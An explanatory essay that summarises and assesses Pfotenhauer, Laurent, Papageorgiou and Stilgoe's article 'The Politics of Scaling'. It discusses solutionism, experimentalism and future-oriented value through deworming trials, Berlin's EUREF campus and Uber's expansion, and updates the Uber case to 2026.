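# "The Politics of Scaling" by Pfotenhauer, Laurent, Papageorgiou and Stilgoe

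## What the paper means by scaling, and where the idea comes from

*The politics of scaling* is an article by Sebastian Pfotenhauer, Brice Laurent, Kyriaki Papageorgiou and Jack Stilgoe about the demand that innovations "scale up". It appeared online in *Social Studies of Science* on 8 October 2021 and in print in the journal's February 2022 issue. Scaling up a product, project or policy means extending it to many more people or places. The authors argue that firms, funders and governments now prize this so highly that the prospect of expansion influences which problems get attention, which solutions seem sensible, and who has a say.

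All four authors study innovation. Pfotenhauer, a professor of innovation research at the Technical University of Munich (TUM), took a doctorate in physics before moving into technology policy. Laurent, at the Centre de Sociologie de l'Innovation in Paris, had written about nanotechnology and democracy. Papageorgiou, at ESADE Business School in Spain, had written about laboratories for social innovation, and Stilgoe, at University College London, about self-driving cars. Pfotenhauer's TUM profile page, *Prof. Dr. Sebastian Pfotenhauer*, gives the article's earlier title as "Can it scale? Coming to terms with the politics of scaling". Investors often ask founders "Can it scale?", and "The Politics of Scaling" examines what happens when ministries and charities start asking the same question.

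Their common field is science and technology studies (STS), which examines how science, technology and society shape one another. The Harvard STS Program's *What is STS?* describes two streams in the field, and "The Politics of Scaling" draws on both. Researchers in one stream study science itself as a social institution, and ask, for instance, what makes a fact credible. Those in the other study the effects and control of technology, including how to set safety standards and who should take part in technical decisions. Sheila Jasanoff, who built up STS at two American universities, notes in *The Floating Ampersand* (2016) that both streams are called STS.

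STS scholars have long held that technologies have politics, meaning that a design distributes power and embodies choices about how to live. For example, a hypothetical ticket machine that takes only bank cards determines who can travel, though nobody was consulted. "The Politics of Scaling" adds a companion idea, the politics of scaling, which holds that both the process of scaling up and the pursuit of it distribute power and choices. If only one station has the card-only machine, a passenger with cash can walk to the next station. Once every station has it, that passenger cannot travel, even though the design is unchanged. The ambition to expand may also have shaped the design from the start, if the operator chose cards because cash is awkward to collect from a thousand stations.

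### A word that the actors use

"Scale" used to be mainly an analyst's category, a term that researchers apply from outside to sort what they observe. Geographers used it for the reach of a thing, social scientists for nested levels of analysis, and economists to calculate the marginal cost of production. "The Politics of Scaling" argues that it has now become an actors' category, a term that the people under study use themselves and act on. The paper describes it as "an imperative and framing device for businesses, governments and NGOs alike". People invoke it to settle what is worth doing, what the rules are, and what counts as a problem or a solution.

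Comparing this claim with some older ideas shows that it is more than a complaint about big companies. Economies of scale concern costs. A factory that makes more cars can often make each one more cheaply, and a manager can measure that without believing that every enterprise ought to grow. Research on the diffusion of innovations studies how a new thing spreads through a population, and it too can proceed without any view on whether the thing should spread. Ordinarily, a firm grows because it has succeeded in selling something people like. "The Politics of Scaling" says that large technology firms frequently aim to "scale up first and profit later", which makes growth the plan rather than a result of success.

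The authors treat the older ideas of economies of scale and diffusion as particular ways of calculating, not as neutral ones, and say that they also need people and equipment to make them work. But they claim that the use of scale as a test that a proposal must pass is new.

The Harvard STS Program had already made the same argument about the word "innovation" in *Traveling Imaginaries of Innovation*, a research proposal from about 2014. It observed that academics had once used the word to explain in retrospect how economies grew, but policymakers, consultants and managers had since turned innovation into something to pursue. Its examples all came from July 2014, when Alberta launched an innovation council, the African Union adopted an innovation strategy, and Chicago approved a plan for an innovation district. Pfotenhauer had been a fellow of the Harvard programme. "The Politics of Scaling",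 published in 2021, narrows the argument to one demand that people make of innovations, which is that they scale. It faces the same difficulty as the proposal, since showing that a word changes people's decisions takes much closer work than showing that everyone uses it.

### Plantations, laboratories and co-production

The most direct source of the idea is the anthropologist Anna Tsing, who defines scalability in *On Nonscalability* (2012) as "the ability to expand without distorting the framework". She starts with the image of a computer screen, where a user can zoom in and out and the picture stays intact at every size. She argues that the world does not come in neatly nested sizes like this, and that people have to work hard to make things scalable.

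Tsing's model is the European plantation in the New World. Colonists wiped out the native population and brought in coerced workers and crops that had no ties to the place. Because neither workers nor crops depended on local relationships, a planter could treat one plot much like another and extend the system across different landscapes. Pfotenhauer and his co-authors take three features of the sugarcane plantation from her account: alienation, interchangeability and expansion. Factory owners later adopted the formula. Tsing adds that the profits depended on planters leaving extermination and slavery out of their accounts. Her "nonscalability theory" focuses on the ruins such projects leave behind and the living diversity they never fully remove.

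The authors take from Tsing the idea that expanding without changing is an achievement, and that those who expand tend not to count the harm it does. They don't argue "that non-scalability is inherently good", and they don't read Tsing as arguing it either. On their reading, she thinks nonscalable projects deserve attention because they hold relationships that scalable ones erase. They also reject the idea that scaling always flattens difference. General Motors, Walmart and McDonald's connect pockets of cheap labour with distant places of consumption, and they need the two to stay different. This seems to me a real amendment to the plantation model, which on its own would suggest that operating at a large scale requires sameness everywhere.

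The second source is about what has to change around a thing for it to stay the same. Latour (1999), in *Give Me a Laboratory and I Will Raise the World*, an abridged reprint of a 1983 essay, retells how Louis Pasteur dealt with anthrax in French livestock. Before Pasteur, veterinarians treated anthrax as a local matter of soils, winds, farming methods and individual animals. Pasteur first set up a makeshift laboratory on a farm and learned how the disease behaved there. He then took only the bacillus back to Paris and grew it free of competing organisms until he could see it. He could start small outbreaks at will by infecting animals he chose. Later he learned to weaken the microbe, and animals exposed to the weak form could resist the strong one.

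That gave Pasteur a vaccine that worked in Paris, but Latour argues that it would have failed if he had simply handed flasks of it to farmers. Before the public trial at Pouilly-le-Fort, Pasteur's side negotiated the conditions with the agricultural societies, and the farm had to adopt some laboratory practices: disinfection, cleanliness, proper storage, correct timing and record-keeping. Wherever people changed the procedure, as in a dispute with the Italians, the vaccine stopped working. As Latour puts it, "Scientific facts are like trains, they do not work off their rails." In his account, the vaccine never really left the laboratory, because it spread through France only as laboratory conditions were extended to farms.

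Pfotenhauer and his co-authors generalise from this that a technology spreads when society comes to resemble the conditions of the laboratory, and that those who control the centre of the resulting network gain power. One of their own examples is the self-driving car. Moving it from the test track to public roads takes more hardware and data, but it may also take new ways of driving, policing and planning.

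The phrase "resemble the laboratory" can make the anthrax case sound more sinister than it was. French farms adopted a fairly short list of routines and a yearly inoculation, and their sheep stopped dying. Latour tells readers there is no need to look for Pasteur's hidden motives, and it is Pfotenhauer and his co-authors who ask who gains and who loses. The anthrax case supports their claim that extension rearranges society, but whether the rearrangement does more harm than good has to be judged case by case.

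The third source is co-production, a term Jasanoff (2004) uses in *States of Knowledge* for the proposition that our ways of knowing and representing the world are "inseparable from the ways in which we choose to live in it". Knowledge needs institutions to support it, and institutions depend on knowledge, so the two develop together. This is incompatible with the view that a finished technology arrives in a society and then has "impacts" on it.

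An innovation therefore needs more than technical merit to take hold in a new place. The receiving country has its own laws, ways of deciding what counts as proof, and idea of what kind of country it is, and all of these have to adjust along with the innovation. Pfotenhauer and Jasanoff (2017) gave this some empirical support in *Panacea or diagnosis?*, which compares the "MIT model" of innovation, named after the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in the United Kingdom, Portugal and Singapore. They concluded that success depended less on faithfully executing a sound universal model than on how well each society worked out what it wanted from innovation and tailored its strategy to that.

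"The Politics of Scaling" criticizes a hidden assumption in promises to scale something up, which is that technology, institutions and shared meanings will change together. When they don't, public controversy follows, and the paper treats it as a sign that the three are no longer aligned for at least part of society. The paper also stresses the role of imagination. The STS scholar Stephen Hilgartner coined the term "vanguard visions" for futures that a small group pursues before the wider public has accepted them, and a plan to reach a billion users is one such vision.

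### What changed with venture-funded platforms

None of the three sources is about start-ups, and the authors concede that ambitions to scale are as old as modern development projects. But they think the appetite for "quantity, speed and scale" is new, and write that it "seems to have a constitutive quality of its own". Investors select companies for their capacity to grow very large very fast, and policymakers have begun to favor small experiments whose stated purpose is to reshape whole societies later.

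"The Politics of Scaling" takes its first example from the investor Peter Thiel, who told founders in *Zero to One* (2014) that every company in a good venture portfolio needs "the potential to succeed at vast scale". Thiel's reason is that venture returns follow a power law, in which a few companies end up worth vastly more than all the rest. Suppose a fund puts equal sums into ten start-ups, nine fail completely, and the backers want three times their money. The tenth company must then return thirty times what the fund put into it. A sound business that could at best triple in value has no place in that portfolio, however useful its product. This is the clearest mechanism in the opening pages because it shows how scalability can become a condition for funding without anyone being especially greedy or grandiose.

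The second example is blitzscaling, a term that Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, and Chris Yeh popularised in a 2018 book. A company that blitzscales seeks massive scale at great speed in order to dominate a market. It puts speed ahead of efficiency and accepts the risk of "potentially disastrous defeat". Waste that would look like bad management in an ordinary firm is deliberate here, because the first company to get big is expected to win the market.

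"The Politics of Scaling" takes its public policy example from the European Commission's "mission-oriented innovation". The economist Mariana Mazzucato promoted the idea, and the Commission built it into Horizon Europe, its research funding programme. A mission falls between a grand challenge, such as climate change, and the individual projects that might help with it, and it gives many organisations a common direction. I find this example weaker than the other two. Thiel, Hoffman and Yeh explicitly talk about scale, but in the mission example the description of the pieces as "scalable" is the paper's own, and the scheme could also be read as a method of coordination. The parallel between venture capital and public funding may well hold, but it needs more support than this.

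### Three snapshots, and a little about AI

The authors support their argument with what they call snapshots, short accounts of the ride-hailing company Uber, an energy campus in Berlin and randomised trials in development economics. The snapshots condense material from larger research projects, some of it already published. The authors say they chose the three for their partly overlapping timelines and their relevance to the conceptual questions. They identify three elements of the politics of scaling common to the snapshots: solutionism, experimentalism and future-oriented value.

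"The Politics of Scaling" develops concepts and does not claim to test a hypothesis. The authors chose cases in which people talk constantly about scaling, so they were almost certain to find such talk. They include no comparison case in which a funder ignored scalability, and they do not estimate how common the preoccupation with scaling is. A panel announcement from 4S, the Society for Social Studies of Science, also suggests that the research agenda was still open to contributions. The organisers describe "an obsession" with scaling up, where the article has "a fixation", and invite other scholars to bring their own cases. Readers can fairly ask whether the concepts identify something real and useful in the cases of Uber or Berlin, but claims about innovation in general would need a different kind of study.

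AI plays a small part in the paper. It appears in the discussion of Uber's trials of self-driving cars, one of which killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, and in a passing mention of facial recognition tests in China and Germany. The authors also criticise the "AI ethics" initiatives of Google and Facebook as a convenient kind of self-criticism, built on universal principles that apply at any size and so avoid the question of how the companies got so large. They raise a related concern about "ethics by design", the proposal to build ethical safeguards into a technology from the start, which they mention for AI, neurotechnology and gene editing. They think good design matters, but that the politics of a technology shift again as it expands. Pfotenhauer and colleagues use "scaling" to mean the spread of products, projects and policies, and do not discuss model scaling, the practice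 of training AI models with more parameters, data and computation.

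## How scalability selects problems and turns local trials into proof

Before an innovation has spread, solutionism affects which problem people decide to solve, and experimentalism affects what they accept as evidence that they have solved it.

Pfotenhauer and colleagues define solutionism as framing a problem in response to a solution that is already available, often a technical one. They call it a close relative of the "technological fix", an older term for using a device to deal with a social problem, but don't explain how the two differ. The difference is whether the problem or the solution comes first. A health ministry that pays for a new drug to reduce obesity is applying a technological fix, because it had the problem before the drug. A company that already sells a nutrition-tracking app has a reason to describe obesity as a lack of information about meals, which would be solutionism.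 Once people accept that description, the app looks like a fair substitute for regulating the food industry. The demand for scale further narrows which problems get attention, because a problem now seems relevant only if a scalable solution can address it.

Experimentalism is the assumption that a trial at one site can establish that a solution works, and that a government or firm can then extend it to a whole society by doing more of the same. It draws on the authority of scientific experiments but uses the trial to advance a solution that is already favoured. Researchers, by contrast, replicate a study to find out whether its result holds up, and they learn something if it doesn't. For example, Aiken, Davey and colleagues (2014) re-examined a well-known Kenyan trial in *Reanalysis of health and educational impacts of a school-based deworming program*. "The Politics of Scaling" quotes a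 development research centre that speaks of "replicating and expanding a successful evaluated pilot to similar contexts", where "replicating" means copying the programme, with no need to repeat the test.

### From a deworming pill to "solving poverty"

That centre is the Abdul Latif Jameel Poverty Action Lab (J-PAL) at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, co-founded by the economists Abhijit Banerjee and Esther Duflo. In 2019 they shared the Nobel prize in economics with Michael Kremer for their experimental approach to reducing poverty. Their main tool is the randomised controlled trial. Researchers might pick 50 of 100 villages by lot, give them a programme and leave the other 50 as they are. Because the villages were chosen at random, the two groups should be alike on average, so a later difference between them is an estimate of the programme's average effect.

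Pfotenhauer and colleagues trace the reasoning that leads from one such programme to the end of poverty. Drugs manufactured in another country reduce worm infections, children with fewer worms attend school more, schooling gives them skills, and skilled people can take part in the global knowledge economy. They call these improvements important achievements, but object that this reasoning turns the poverty of a continent into something a pill can tackle. It leaves out underinvestment in teachers and school buildings, dysfunctional governments, the lack of legal protection against child labour, trade agreements, migration policy and how global supply chains work.

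J-PAL is explicit about its ambition to scale. By about 2020 it reported that programmes scaled up after evaluation by its affiliated researchers had reached over 400 million people. J-PAL's *From Pilot to Policy* now gives a figure of over 850 million, but this covers programmes and policies "informed by" evaluations, a looser test, so the difference between the two figures doesn't measure growth. Both figures count people reached, some of whom may not have benefited.

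J-PAL's work also goes beyond handing out pills. Its featured projects for 2025 include a mathematics curriculum in Indian schools, a national school reform in Morocco and markets for pollution permits in India. The featured projects still involve teachers and governments, but none of them deals with trade rules or migration policy.

### Two deworming trials

*The Politics of Scaling* cites an experiment "in the Delhi area" that, it says, showed that deworming helped school participation and inspired policies in Africa and India. Bobonis, Miguel and Puri-Sharma (2006) reported the Delhi trial's results in *Anemia and School Participation*, but the trial did not test deworming alone. According to J-PAL's *Balwadi Deworming in India*, the charity Pratham worked with 200 preschools and 2,392 children aged two to six in the city's slums. At the start, 69% of the children were anaemic and 30%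 had worms. Children in the treatment group received iron and deworming drugs together, while both groups received vitamin A. Preschool participation rose by 5.8 percentage points, which cut absence by about a fifth, but the trial's design cannot show how much of the gain came from the iron.

*Worms* (Miguel and Kremer, 2004) reports the trial in western Kenya that was behind the large deworming campaigns. A Dutch charity phased free treatment into 75 rural primary schools with over 30,000 pupils. One group of 25 schools started in 1998, another in 1999 and the last in 2001, so the schools still waiting served as the comparison. Absence fell by at least a quarter in the treated schools. Untreated children nearby also had fewer worms and came to school more often, because treated children passed on fewer infections. Counting these spillovers, Miguel and Kremer put the cost of an extra year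 of school participation at $3.50. They found no improvement in test scores, but noted that the extra attendance was too small to produce a detectable one.

So the original Kenyan results support the claim that pills raise attendance, but not the claim that attendance improves skills. In *Twenty-year economic impacts of deworming*, Hamory, Miguel and colleagues (2021) later looked for former pupils up to two decades after treatment and surveyed about 84% of them. They compared the 50 schools that started early with the 25 that started late, whose pupils got two to three fewer years of deworming. Former pupils of the early schools spent 14% more on consumption and earned 13% more per hour, with most of the gains among men and those who had been older at the time. These gains are much larger than critics of a "pill for poverty" might expect, but a 13% rise in hourly earnings in one Kenyan district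 is far from solving poverty.

The trial's location also matters. Over 90% of the Kenyan children had worms at the start, three times the rate in Delhi. *Combination Deworming*, an assessment by the charity evaluator GiveWell, notes that infections in the Kenyan trial were substantially heavier than in most places where deworming now happens, and calls the long-run evidence suggestive but not conclusive.

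The wider dispute over mass treatment became known as the "worm wars". According to the Center for Global Development's *Mapping the Worm Wars*, it was over whether treating every child, infected or not, is a cost-effective way to raise attendance. Everyone agreed on treating children who were ill with worms. In *Public health deworming programmes for soil-transmitted helminths in children*, Taylor-Robinson and colleagues (2019) reviewed 50 trials with 84,336 participants, plus one trial of a million children, for Cochrane, a network that assesses medical evidence. They found no apparent improvement in height, cognition or school performance, and judged the evidence on attendance too inconsistent to settle the question.

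*A positive consequence of the COVID-19 pandemic*, an overview of the treatment of neglected tropical diseases, reports that the Cochrane review estimates an average weight gain of 0.11 kg and a competing review estimates 0.13 kg. The rival camps could draw opposite conclusions from these similar estimates because the Cochrane confidence interval just includes zero and the other does not.

### Can a result be local and still scale?

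Pfotenhauer and colleagues report that critics of randomised trials see a contradiction in treating findings as both specific to their context and scalable. The economist Angus Deaton and the philosopher Nancy Cartwright make this point more carefully. In the working-paper version of their article, they argue that a trial's estimate applies only to its sample, and that anyone who extends it to other people has to justify doing so. But in *Understanding and misunderstanding randomized controlled trials* (2018), they also think it unhelpful to demand that a single trial hold everywhere. They want trials to contribute to a larger body of work on "why things work".

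Some of the people who run trials have a similar answer. In *The Generalizability Puzzle*, Bates and Glennerster argue that human behaviour generalises better than particular programmes do. In one of their examples, the charity Seva Mandir held regular immunisation camps in rural India and, at some, gave parents a kilogram of lentils for each childhood immunisation. A health ministry elsewhere could usefully ask whether parents there also put off vaccinations they don't object to, and whether a small reward would persuade them not to delay, but it would learn little by asking whether lentils work in its own country.

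Teaching slides from the research charity Innovations for Poverty Action (IPA, 2024) set out a procedure for this. Planners start with a theory of why the programme worked, then check whether local needs and conditions fit that theory, how strong the general evidence is for the change in behaviour, and whether anyone can carry the programme out well. This removes the contradiction because planners no longer treat the original estimate as universal, but it also means the trial supplies only part of the proof. The World Health Organization's deworming policy already includes a simple check of this kind, recommending mass treatment in schools only where more than 20% of people are infected.

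In Kenya's schools, the difficulty was carrying out the programme well. Earlier trials had found that pupils learned more when charities hired extra teachers on short contracts. In *Experimental evidence on scaling up education reforms in Kenya*, Bold, Kimenyi and colleagues (2018) tested whether the government could do the same. Of 192 state primary schools, 64 got a contract teacher through the charity World Vision, 64 through the government, and 64 got none. Test scores rose by about 0.18 standard deviations in the World Vision group. In the government group, where the contracts were identical, the effect was indistinguishable from zero.

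Bold and colleagues found that differences between the teachers explained little of the gap. The teachers' union had responded to the prospect of 18,000 contract teachers nationwide by demanding permanent jobs for them, and a teacher who expects a permanent job has less reason to fear losing a temporary one. Administration was also weaker. According to J-PAL's *The Effect of a Contract Teacher Program Scale-up on Student Learning*, government-hired teachers waited longer for late pay, an average of three months compared with two, and fewer of their schools had a monitoring visit. Bold and colleagues are less certain of these explanations than of the test scores.

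The pilot began in June 2010, and by October, under political pressure from outside the education ministry, the government had hired all 18,000 teachers without waiting for the results or adopting the contract terms that later turned out to work best. This is a purer case of experimentalism than anything in the deworming story, because the trial lent authority to a decision that the government made independently of it. Yet it took a randomised trial to expose the failure, and Bold and colleagues cite the deworming campaigns as proof that governments can sometimes scale up what a charity has tested, although distributing pills requires far less of a ministry than employing teachers.

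Supporters of trials also appeal to efficiency. J-PAL argues that as aid budgets shrink, money should go to programmes that are both effective and cheap for what they achieve. *Should the WHO withdraw support for mass deworming?*, a defence of mass treatment, estimates that children gain more than 35 times as much weight per dollar from deworming as from school meals. This is a serious argument, because a wasted dollar could have treated another child. But it compares programmes by a single outcome that somebody has already chosen. School meals also relieve hunger, which weight gain measures only partly. The efficiency argument can help a funder find the cheapest way to reach a goal, but it doesn't answer Pfotenhauer and colleagues' question of who picked the goal.

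### A fenced campus as a stand-in for Berlin

The European Energy Forum (EUREF) campus opened in Berlin in 2008 as a model for Germany's *Energiewende*, the national shift to sustainable energy. It is a living lab, a site for testing new technologies under supposedly real conditions. Companies there worked on small smart grids, electric scooters, charging points in lamp posts and apps for finding them. Many of those involved saw a test on the campus as a stand-in for a test in Berlin or another large European city. One engineer said they developed technologies "in a very small, scalable way".

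Unlike the city it stood in for, EUREF occupies private land behind fences and guarded gates, which gave companies some freedom from Germany's strict rules, for instance on road traffic and the design of charging stations. Some Berliners called the place a "UFO". This freedom made experiments easier but weakened them as proof. If a charging station works on the campus partly because the usual rules don't apply, its success is weak evidence that it would work on the street outside. Latour's account of Pasteur would suggest that the street has to become more like the campus, but a city would have to persuade many more people than a landlord does to make that change.

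Much of the campus's work was showing national and international delegations that the *Energiewende* was feasible and that German companies had technology to sell. Engineers may learn more from a prototype that keeps failing than from the finished products visitors want to see. Pfotenhauer and colleagues report repeated conflicts between business and engineering staff over how to use the site, and say that pressure to display market-ready products can end experiments early.

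Over ten years, EUREF's managers also changed the problem that the campus was supposed to solve. They presented it first as an answer to the *Energiewende*, then to the needs of "smart cities", and later to those of a Green New Deal. The technologies on show stayed much the same throughout, which makes this the article's best evidence of solutionism.

*The Politics of Scaling* concludes that EUREF "arguably" fell short of transforming Berlin. The hedge is appropriate, since the paper gives no figures for the take-up of EUREF's technologies in the city, and much of the underlying research comes from Pfotenhauer's own group. Other regions copied the campus itself, as a way to attract companies and revive a district. *Rescaling low-carbon transformations*, a geographical study, makes a compatible criticism of urban living labs in general, that their supporters assume results will carry over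 to other places and larger scales. EUREF's imitators apparently didn't need such results, because they were copying a property development that had already drawn companies and visitors.

### Who agreed to be tested?

A trial that stands in for society also has to involve some of its members. Facebook once altered the mix of positive and negative posts shown to 689,003 users, without their knowledge, to test whether this changed the tone of their own posts. For consent, platform companies usually rely on a clause deep in their terms of use, which people must accept in full to use the service. Medical researchers who experiment on a population typically have to meet much stricter standards, including some form of informed consent.

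Facebook had already scaled up and could run its test on its existing users, so the test doesn't fit the pattern of a local trial that later spreads. Facebook could, at least in principle, have asked those users clearly and let them refuse. But in a living lab, such as a street where a company is testing self-driving cars, pedestrians can't opt out. Individual consent won't work there, so some public body has to decide for everyone.

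Pfotenhauer and colleagues suggest that living labs could become "zones of greater scrutiny" instead of places with lighter rules. Companies, regulators and residents would then develop a technology and its rules together, and the experiment would be valuable partly for the public debate it allowed. They add that existing sites lack the political will for this, but they don't say who would scrutinise a test or who could stop it. The proposal would help even the companies, because passing a test under strict rules would be better evidence that a technology could work in an ordinary city.

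### How much of the argument the cases support

The authors don't set out their reasoning as formal premises, but it can be reconstructed like this:

1. Funders and governments favour solutions that can scale up.
2. People who propose solutions therefore define problems so that a scalable solution fits them.
3. Funders and governments then accept success at one site as proof that the solution will work across a society.
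4. As a result, other answers lose money and attention, including some better ones.

If all four hold, the preference for scale helps to decide which problems a society tackles, whatever the merits of the alternatives.

J-PAL and EUREF both clearly value scale. EUREF also supports the claim that scalability shapes how problems are defined, although its managers may have been following whichever policy theme had public money behind it, in which case subsidies mattered more than scalability. Deworming supports the claim less well, because Miguel and Kremer presented the pills as a cheap way to raise school attendance, a much smaller claim than solving poverty, and published the disappointing result on test scores. Development economics offers mixed evidence that local success is accepted as proof. Kenya's government expanded its teacher programme before the pilot had finished, but trial researchers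 have published methods for judging whether a result will hold elsewhere.

Neither case shows that better answers lost out. Whether selecting for scalability excludes better answers, or only costlier ones, depends partly on what the funder wants. For attendance per dollar, a deworming drug that costs less than a dollar per child per year is very good value, and a funder who rejects smaller classes on that basis has rejected a costlier answer. For learning, the Kenyan trials suggest that selecting for scalability can exclude the better answer, as far as two separate studies can be compared. Deworming did not raise test scores in its first two years, but contract teachers hired through World Vision did. World Vision works in only a small fraction of Kenya's districts, so a funder who insisted on national reach would have rejected the programme that taught children more.

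A government cannot give half its villages a new trade agreement and keep the other half as a comparison. A funder who accepts only randomised evidence will therefore exclude trade agreements, however cheap or effective they might be. But handing out pills doesn't stop a government from negotiating over trade, and different ministries often handle the two. To show that the pills displaced anything, someone would have to compare what a donor funded before and after it began to ask for scalable, trial-tested proposals.

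## How promised growth creates value, and why the authors want scaling governed throughout

Investors and donors often fund a project before anyone knows whether it will work on a large scale. Pfotenhauer and colleagues use "future-oriented value" for the worth claimed for a project today because of its promised growth. It can be financial, as when investors buy shares in a company that loses money, or moral, as when a charity backs a small scheme that might one day help millions. People who promise scale often offer both kinds of value. Peter Diamandis, a co-founder of the Silicon Valley training organisation Singularity University, tells entrepreneurs that "the best way to become a billionaire is to solve a billion-person problem".

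It is normal to pay for future growth, as the buyer of a young orchard does. But the value of a company like Uber, unlike that of an orchard, depends on drivers, passengers and regulators going along with its plans, which can require a city to change its traffic rules. Pfotenhauer and colleagues object that people such as gig-economy drivers, or pedestrians on a test route, share the risks of these projects but rarely help decide what the projects are for.

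### Why a fund prefers a long shot

An invented example shows the investor's side. A fund has $20 million to invest for ten years. It could put $1 million into each of 20 steady companies that grow by 8% a year, and end up with about $43 million. Or it could put $1 million into each of 20 start-ups that each have a 1-in-20 chance of returning $100 million and otherwise return nothing. On average, one start-up succeeds and the fund ends up with $100 million.

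The start-ups are a better bet for the fund than for anyone else involved. If each start-up succeeds or fails independently, there is a 36% chance that all 20 fail, but for a fund that backs 100 start-ups, the chance that all of them fail is below 1%. A founder has only one company and a 95% chance of losing it. Its workers can't spread their risk across a portfolio either.

The hundredfold bet also beats steady growth whenever the chance of success is above about 2.2%. Nobody can reliably tell whether a new company's chance is 2% or 5%, so the decision to invest depends heavily on how convincingly the founder describes a vast market. This explains why, in Pfotenhauer and colleagues' account, every firm in the portfolio has to claim that it can scale, although founders and investors know that most will fail or become parts of other companies' systems.

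A company can then use the investors' money to gain market share. A ride-hailing company, for example, can charge less than a trip costs to provide and cover the loss with that money. Cheap rides attract passengers, passengers attract drivers, and more drivers shorten waits, which attracts more passengers. Economists call this a network effect. Investors tolerate the losses because they expect rivals to give up and the survivor to earn large profits.

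That expectation supports the company's value long before it makes a profit. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a start-up has a 5% chance of being worth $10 billion. Ignoring the wait, it is worth roughly $500 million now. If entering another city raises the chance to 6%, its value rises by $100 million, though it hasn't earned anything. A ruling that its drivers are employees, or a safety rule that delays a launch, could lower its value by as much. Executives therefore have a reason to fight labour and safety rules while the company is still losing money.

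### Uber up to 2021

Uber is the paper's main example of this mechanism. In little more than a decade it spread to 900 cities in 85 countries, with 75 million active users and 3 million registered drivers. Pfotenhauer and colleagues describe its strategy as "scale first; ask questions later". It undercut competitors' prices and lost billions over several years. When Uber listed on the stock market in May 2019, it was worth about $69 billion, which disappointed investors after bankers had talked of up to $120 billion the year before.

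Uber also experimented on its users as it grew. Its engineers built an experimentation platform, XP, to test new features. Prices, routes and screens could vary with a person's location and past use, so the authors say there is no *one* Uber. A regulator who checks the app in one city may learn little about what drivers see in another.

The authors contrast the benefits of this growth with the harm it did to other people. Uber's head of policy research, Jonathan Hall, and the economist Alan Krueger wrote an article emphasising the flexibility that drivers gained. But a large analysis of ride-hailing found more congestion, less use of public transport and almost no change in car ownership. Uber's valuation doesn't account for the time that bus passengers lose when ride-hailing cars hold them up.

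Self-driving cars promised to remove the cost of drivers, and "The Politics of Scaling" cites the view that Uber's business model could not continue without them. In December 2016 California revoked the registrations of Uber's test cars because the company had refused to apply for a testing permit. Uber moved the cars to Arizona, where the fatal Tempe crash happened in March 2018. In March 2020 the company announced that it would test in San Francisco again and looked forward to "scaling up our efforts". Later that year it sold its self-driving unit to a competitor, Aurora.

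In November 2020, about 59% of California voters backed Proposition 22, which lets app companies treat drivers as independent contractors, with some guaranteed pay and benefits. Uber and other companies spent about $200 million on the campaign. Pfotenhauer and colleagues cite the vote as an example of the "suppression of alternative framings". That overstates what happened, because unions argued publicly against the measure, though with roughly a tenth of the money.

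### Uber since the paper

Uber made its first annual operating profit in 2023, a year its chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, called "an inflection point." Uber reported a record operating income of $1.8 billion for the last quarter of 2025. In the third quarter of 2026 it was $1.4 billion, according to secwatch.observer's *Uber Q3 gross bookings up 20% to $59.8B* (2026). By then Uber had 215 million monthly users, nearly three times the figure in the paper.

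These profits undercut the view that Uber needed self-driving cars to survive, since it became profitable with human drivers. Uber fits the paper's description of "scale up first and profit later" rather well. But its success is little evidence of how the strategy usually turns out, because Uber is one of the rare winners, and most companies that called themselves the "Uber for" something else have failed.

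Uber also hasn't clearly reached the monopoly profits that the authors say it was betting on. Its operating income in that quarter was about 2.3% of gross bookings, the total that customers spent through its apps. A thin margin doesn't rule out power over drivers or local markets, but it is far below the payoff in the invented portfolio. Uber's market value was $156 billion in February 2026, according to AlphaStreet, more than double its value at listing. Individual shareholders did less well, because the 2019 buyers had already paid for much of the growth that followed. A share bought at the 2019 offer price of $45 was worth $66.61 late in 2026, according to ABC Bourse's *Uber dépasse les attentes de Wall Street* (2026), a gain of about 5% a year.

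A trial judge struck down Proposition 22 in 2021, but the California Supreme Court upheld it in July 2024. The court was deciding whether voters could legislate on workers' compensation, so the ruling isn't evidence about whether drivers are better off. It supports the paper's warning that exceptions made for innovative firms can become permanent, but it weakens the description of Uber as operating in a legal grey area, at least on this question in California.

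Uber has replaced its own self-driving programme with partnerships. It has more than 30 partners for robotaxis, autonomous delivery and driverless trucks, according to Begeek's *Uber veut devenir l’infrastructure de la mobilité du futur* (2026). In November 2026 it began tests without a safety driver in four Californian cities, using vehicles developed by Nuro and Lucid. AiSeek's *Uber Begins Driverless Robotaxi Tests in Four Bay Area Cities* (2026) reports that the public launch has been delayed from 2026 to early 2027. Houston is to be the second city to get the service, according to dpa-AFX's *Uber, Nuro And Lucid To Launch Robotaxi Service In Houston By 2027* (2026).

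Uber's promise of future value is as large as ever. Khosrowshahi told investors that autonomous vehicles would unlock "a multitrillion-dollar opportunity", according to PhocusWire's coverage of the 2025 results. In November, ABC Bourse reported that Uber planned to have just over 2,000 autonomous cars by 2027, compared with the 3 million drivers it already had in 2021.

Uber's size has not secured it self-driving technology, either. Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, left Uber's app in Phoenix after a three-year pilot, as Popa reported in *Waymo and Uber quietly part ways in Phoenix* (2026). Waymo will end Uber's exclusivity in Austin and Atlanta and launch its own app there in January 2028, according to Popa's *Waymo to end Uber exclusivity in Austin and Atlanta* (2026). With its own app, Waymo can compete with Uber for the same passengers, so a winner-takes-all outcome looks less likely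 than Uber's early backers hoped.

### Governing the middle

Pfotenhauer and colleagues want innovations scrutinized before, during and after scaling. They think critics of technology tend to miss how a company gets from a prototype to dominance. Many STS scholars focus on the initial design and want the public involved early, while antitrust campaigners ask whether to break up companies that are already enormous.

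"The Politics of Scaling" draws on the "dilemma of control" that David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). People can easily change a technology early on, but they can't yet foresee its effects. By the time they can see the effects, firms, users and laws depend on the technology, and change is hard. When Uber had a few hundred cars in a city, officials could have imposed almost any condition, but they had no congestion figures to justify one. By the time they had the figures, thousands of drivers had bought cars to work for Uber.

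Collingridge's dilemma seems to offer a choice between acting on a technology in ignorance and acting too late. Pfotenhauer and colleagues ask how to govern the technology throughout the time between those two points, while keeping several options open. This directs attention to a period when officials know something and can still act on it, though it doesn't remove the dilemma.

New York limited the growth of ride-hailing in 2018, an example the paper doesn't use. That August, when around 80,000 cars already worked for ride-hailing apps, the city council stopped issuing most new licences for a year while officials studied the effects, and it authorised minimum pay for drivers. New York could do this because it controlled the licences. California had a similar power over Uber's test cars, but a firm can escape one government's scrutiny by moving to another, as Uber did when it took its cars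 to Arizona, which welcomed them.

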